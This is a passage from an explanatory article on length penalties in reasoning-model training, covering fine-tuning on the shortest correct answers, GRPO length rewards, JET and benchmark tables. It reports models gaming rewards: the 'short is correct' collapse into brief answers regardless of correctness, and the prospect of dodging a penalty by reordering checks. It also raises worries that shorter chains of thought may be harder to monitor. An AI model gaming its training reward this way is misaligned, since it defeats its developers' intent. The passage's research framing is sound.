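Supervised fine-tuning on only correct solutions leaves no wrong ones to balance, but the developer can choose which correct ones to use. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) sampled eight solutions to each problem from Qwen3-8B and fine-tuned the model on the shortest correct one. Across seven benchmarks, the average answer length fell from 8,295 tokens to 7,536, while average accuracy barely changed, from 69.9% to 69.7%. Removing the summary that follows the reasoning had a similar effect, which suggests the summary did little to help the model reach its answers.

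### How a length penalty can teach the wrong lesson

In reinforcement learning, developers can lower the reward for long answers. This goes further than fixing GRPO's division by length, because the penalty pushes the model towards short answers.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, tested a simple reward with a length limit on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A correct answer of at most 4,000 tokens earned 1, and every other answer earned 0. The model's answers first shortened quickly, from about 6,000 tokens to 2,000 in one case, and then their length levelled off while accuracy continued to develop.

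They then left some kinds of answers out of the updates to find out which ones mattered. In the table, a dash means that training ignored those answers:

| Short, right | Long, right | Short, wrong | Long, wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Shorter answers, stable training |
| 1 | 0 | – | – | Reasoning collapsed |
| 1 | – | – | 0 | Reasoning collapsed |
| 1 | – | 0 | – | Overlong answers, almost all wrong |
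| 1 | – | 0 | 0 | Longer answers than in the first row, higher accuracy |

In both runs that collapsed, every short answer used in training earned a reward and every long one earned nothing. The model could therefore raise its expected reward by answering briefly, whether or not it was right. When training ignored all wrong answers, the model's answers collapsed in length after about 400 steps, and it stopped reasoning. Wu, Xu and colleagues call this the "short is correct" trap. Including the short wrong answers in the first row prevents it, because the model is then also trained on short answers that fail.

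In the third row, the model trains only on counterexamples, meaning short right answers and long wrong ones. Counterexamples correct a grader's preference for long solutions when the rest of the data has the opposite correlation, but training on them alone is harmful.

Wu, Xu and colleagues got the best balance of length and accuracy by stopping all answers at 4,000 tokens during training, instead of letting them run to 16,000 and giving the long ones no reward. The rewarded answers were roughly the same under both methods, but the unrewarded ones averaged about 4,000 tokens instead of 6,000. The researchers attribute the improvement to the smaller difference in length between rewarded and unrewarded answers.

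Training collapsed on problems that the model solved in at most four of eight attempts, but was stable on easier ones. Wu, Xu and colleagues blame the shortage of rewarded answers on hard problems, which leaves the model little to learn except to write less. Training on just the easier problems led to about the same score on the hard AIME 2025 test as training on the full set.

### Penalties that spare necessary steps

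A penalty on total length treats a long derivation and a long digression alike. *Correct, Concise and Complete* instead penalises only what a model writes after it first reaches the right answer. If a right solution has L tokens and first states the right answer at token F, its penalty is

$$\frac{L - F}{L},$$

and a wrong solution has no penalty. A 4,000-token solution that first states the answer at token 2,500 loses 0.375 of its reward. If the derivation needs all 4,000 tokens, it loses nothing. A model that makes a mistake and later corrects it also pays nothing for the correction.

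But the rule lowers the reward for any check after a right answer, even if the habit of checking would catch mistakes on other problems. A model could also avoid the penalty without writing less, by doing its checks before it states the answer.

Another common approach compares the right answers to one problem with each other. Han and colleagues give a right answer of length ℓ the length reward

$$\alpha(1-\delta)\,\frac{\ell_{\max}-\ell}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}+\varepsilon}+\delta,$$

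where $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are the lengths of the shortest and longest right answers, δ is the minimum reward for a right answer, α sets how fast the reward falls, and ε only prevents division by zero. Wrong answers get no length reward, so being brief never pays on its own.

This formula adjusts to problem difficulty because it never compares an answer to a hard problem with one to an easy problem. However, it exaggerates small differences in length. With α = 1 and δ = 0.5, right answers of 3,000 and 3,010 tokens get 1 and 0.5, the same as right answers of 3,000 and 9,000 tokens.

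A length reward also works only if the model writes some short answers, and a reasoning model may almost never do so. Han and colleagues found that answers under 1,000 tokens were extremely rare among 500 answers to one mathematics problem. They argue that rewards based on such samples fail to encourage concise reasoning. Their method, *JET*, creates short answers by cutting the model's own reasoning at several points and making it answer immediately, then trains on the full and cut versions together. They report that this shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers by 46.3% and raised accuracy by 4.6% on a benchmark of olympiad problems.

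*Shorten After You're Right* (Yuan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also reports gains from "lazy length penalties". Averaged over the training steps, answers were 33% shorter on mathematics with no loss of performance. On logic problems they were 40% shorter, and performance rose by 14 points.

### What do shorter answers cost?

Well-designed penalties often remove a lot of text with little loss of accuracy. Wu, Xu and colleagues applied their recommendations to seven Qwen3 models and tested each eight times on the 30 problems of AIME 2025:

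| Model | Mean accuracy, before and after | Solved at least once in eight, before and after | Mean tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.3% → 24.6% | 26.7% → 36.7% | 14,900 → 8,900 |
| 1.7B | 35.0% → 38.8% | 60.0% → 60.0% | 17,700 → 11,200 |
| 4B Instruct | 45.4% → 46.7% | 66.7% → 70.0% | 9,100 → 4,800 |
| 4B Thinking | 75.8% → 76.3% | 90.0% → 86.7% | 20,900 → 16,000 |
| 8B | 65.8% → 67.1% | 86.7% → 83.3% | 17,900 → 12,800 |
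| 30B Instruct | 60.8% → 60.8% | 83.3% → 76.7% | 6,900 → 5,100 |
| 30B Thinking | 84.2% → 86.3% | 96.7% → 96.7% | 17,300 → 14,800 |

Mean accuracy never fell, but three of the four largest models solved fewer problems at least once. The losses were one or two problems each, so they could be chance, but they would also fit a model that has become more consistent and explores fewer approaches. The models were tested at different points in training, from 100 to 1,440 steps, and the results may be inflated if the researchers chose those points by their test scores.

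*Correct, Concise and Complete* found small losses for most of its models. With its penalty and the fine-tuning that removes summaries, average accuracy over seven benchmarks changed as follows:

| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.9% → 48.3% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.9% → 68.7% | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% → 72.2% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50.3% → 50.7% | 26% |

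Some penalties worked less well. The study also used a measure that counts a correct answer only if it stays under a token threshold, averaged over thresholds up to the original model's mean length. This favours short answers, so a length penalty should raise the score. The study's own penalty raised Qwen3-8B's score from 71.6 to 73.2 without any preliminary fine-tuning, but a penalty based on the shortest and longest answers in each GRPO group lowered it to 70.5.

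Training can shorten a model's answers without removing the correlation between length and correctness. After training with the study's penalty, Qwen3-8B's right and wrong answers were both shorter, but the wrong ones still tended to be longer than the right ones. A grader trained on these answers could still learn to use length to predict correctness.

How much a length penalty appears to reduce accuracy also depends on the token limit in the test. Wu, Xu and colleagues compared several penalties at limits from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. An aggressive one from the Kimi 1.5 model did best at 2,000 tokens because more answers fitted within the limit, but accuracy collapsed at 32,000. With another penalty, accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell early in training and later recovered. Testing at only one limit, or at one point in training, could therefore make either penalty look better or worse than it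 is.

Wu, Xu and colleagues trained only on mathematics problems, but the preference for short answers carried over to programming. A model that has learned to use fewer tokens could also do so on tasks that require patience, such as proofreading a long text word by word, and mathematics benchmarks wouldn't reveal the problem.

A length penalty could also make models harder to supervise. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor for misbehaviour. But as with the giraffe estimates, a correlation with length doesn't show what happens when training changes the length. To find out, researchers would have to monitor the same model on the same tasks before and after training with a penalty.

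### How much of the length effect should remain?

Removing every connection between length and a score can make the score less accurate. In the two-teacher table, 96% of the strong teacher's 6,000-token solutions are correct, but only 72% of its 9,000-token solutions are. A grader that can't follow the mathematics would therefore estimate correctness more accurately by giving the longer solutions a lower score than by scoring both the same.

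*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* is designed to remove the length trend from a model's uncertainty score while preserving the part of that trend that reflects output quality. It fits one line to the score against length and another to quality against length. The second line is included because quality does vary with length in some tasks, such as summarisation.

The second line doesn't show why quality varies with length, though. In the pooled two-teacher data, longer solutions are right more often because the better teacher wrote them, so the method would preserve the link that a developer might want to remove. Fitting the line separately for each teacher would give a negative slope, since each teacher's longer solutions are less reliable. Even that slope only compares different solutions, so it doesn't show how lengthening one of them would affect its correctness.

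How much a score should rely on length therefore depends on its purpose. A developer can use length to choose which answers a person should check, as long as the new answers come from the same model and address similar problems. A score used to train a model must meet Fein and colleagues' stricter standard, because training can change the length of the model's answers without changing how often they are right.
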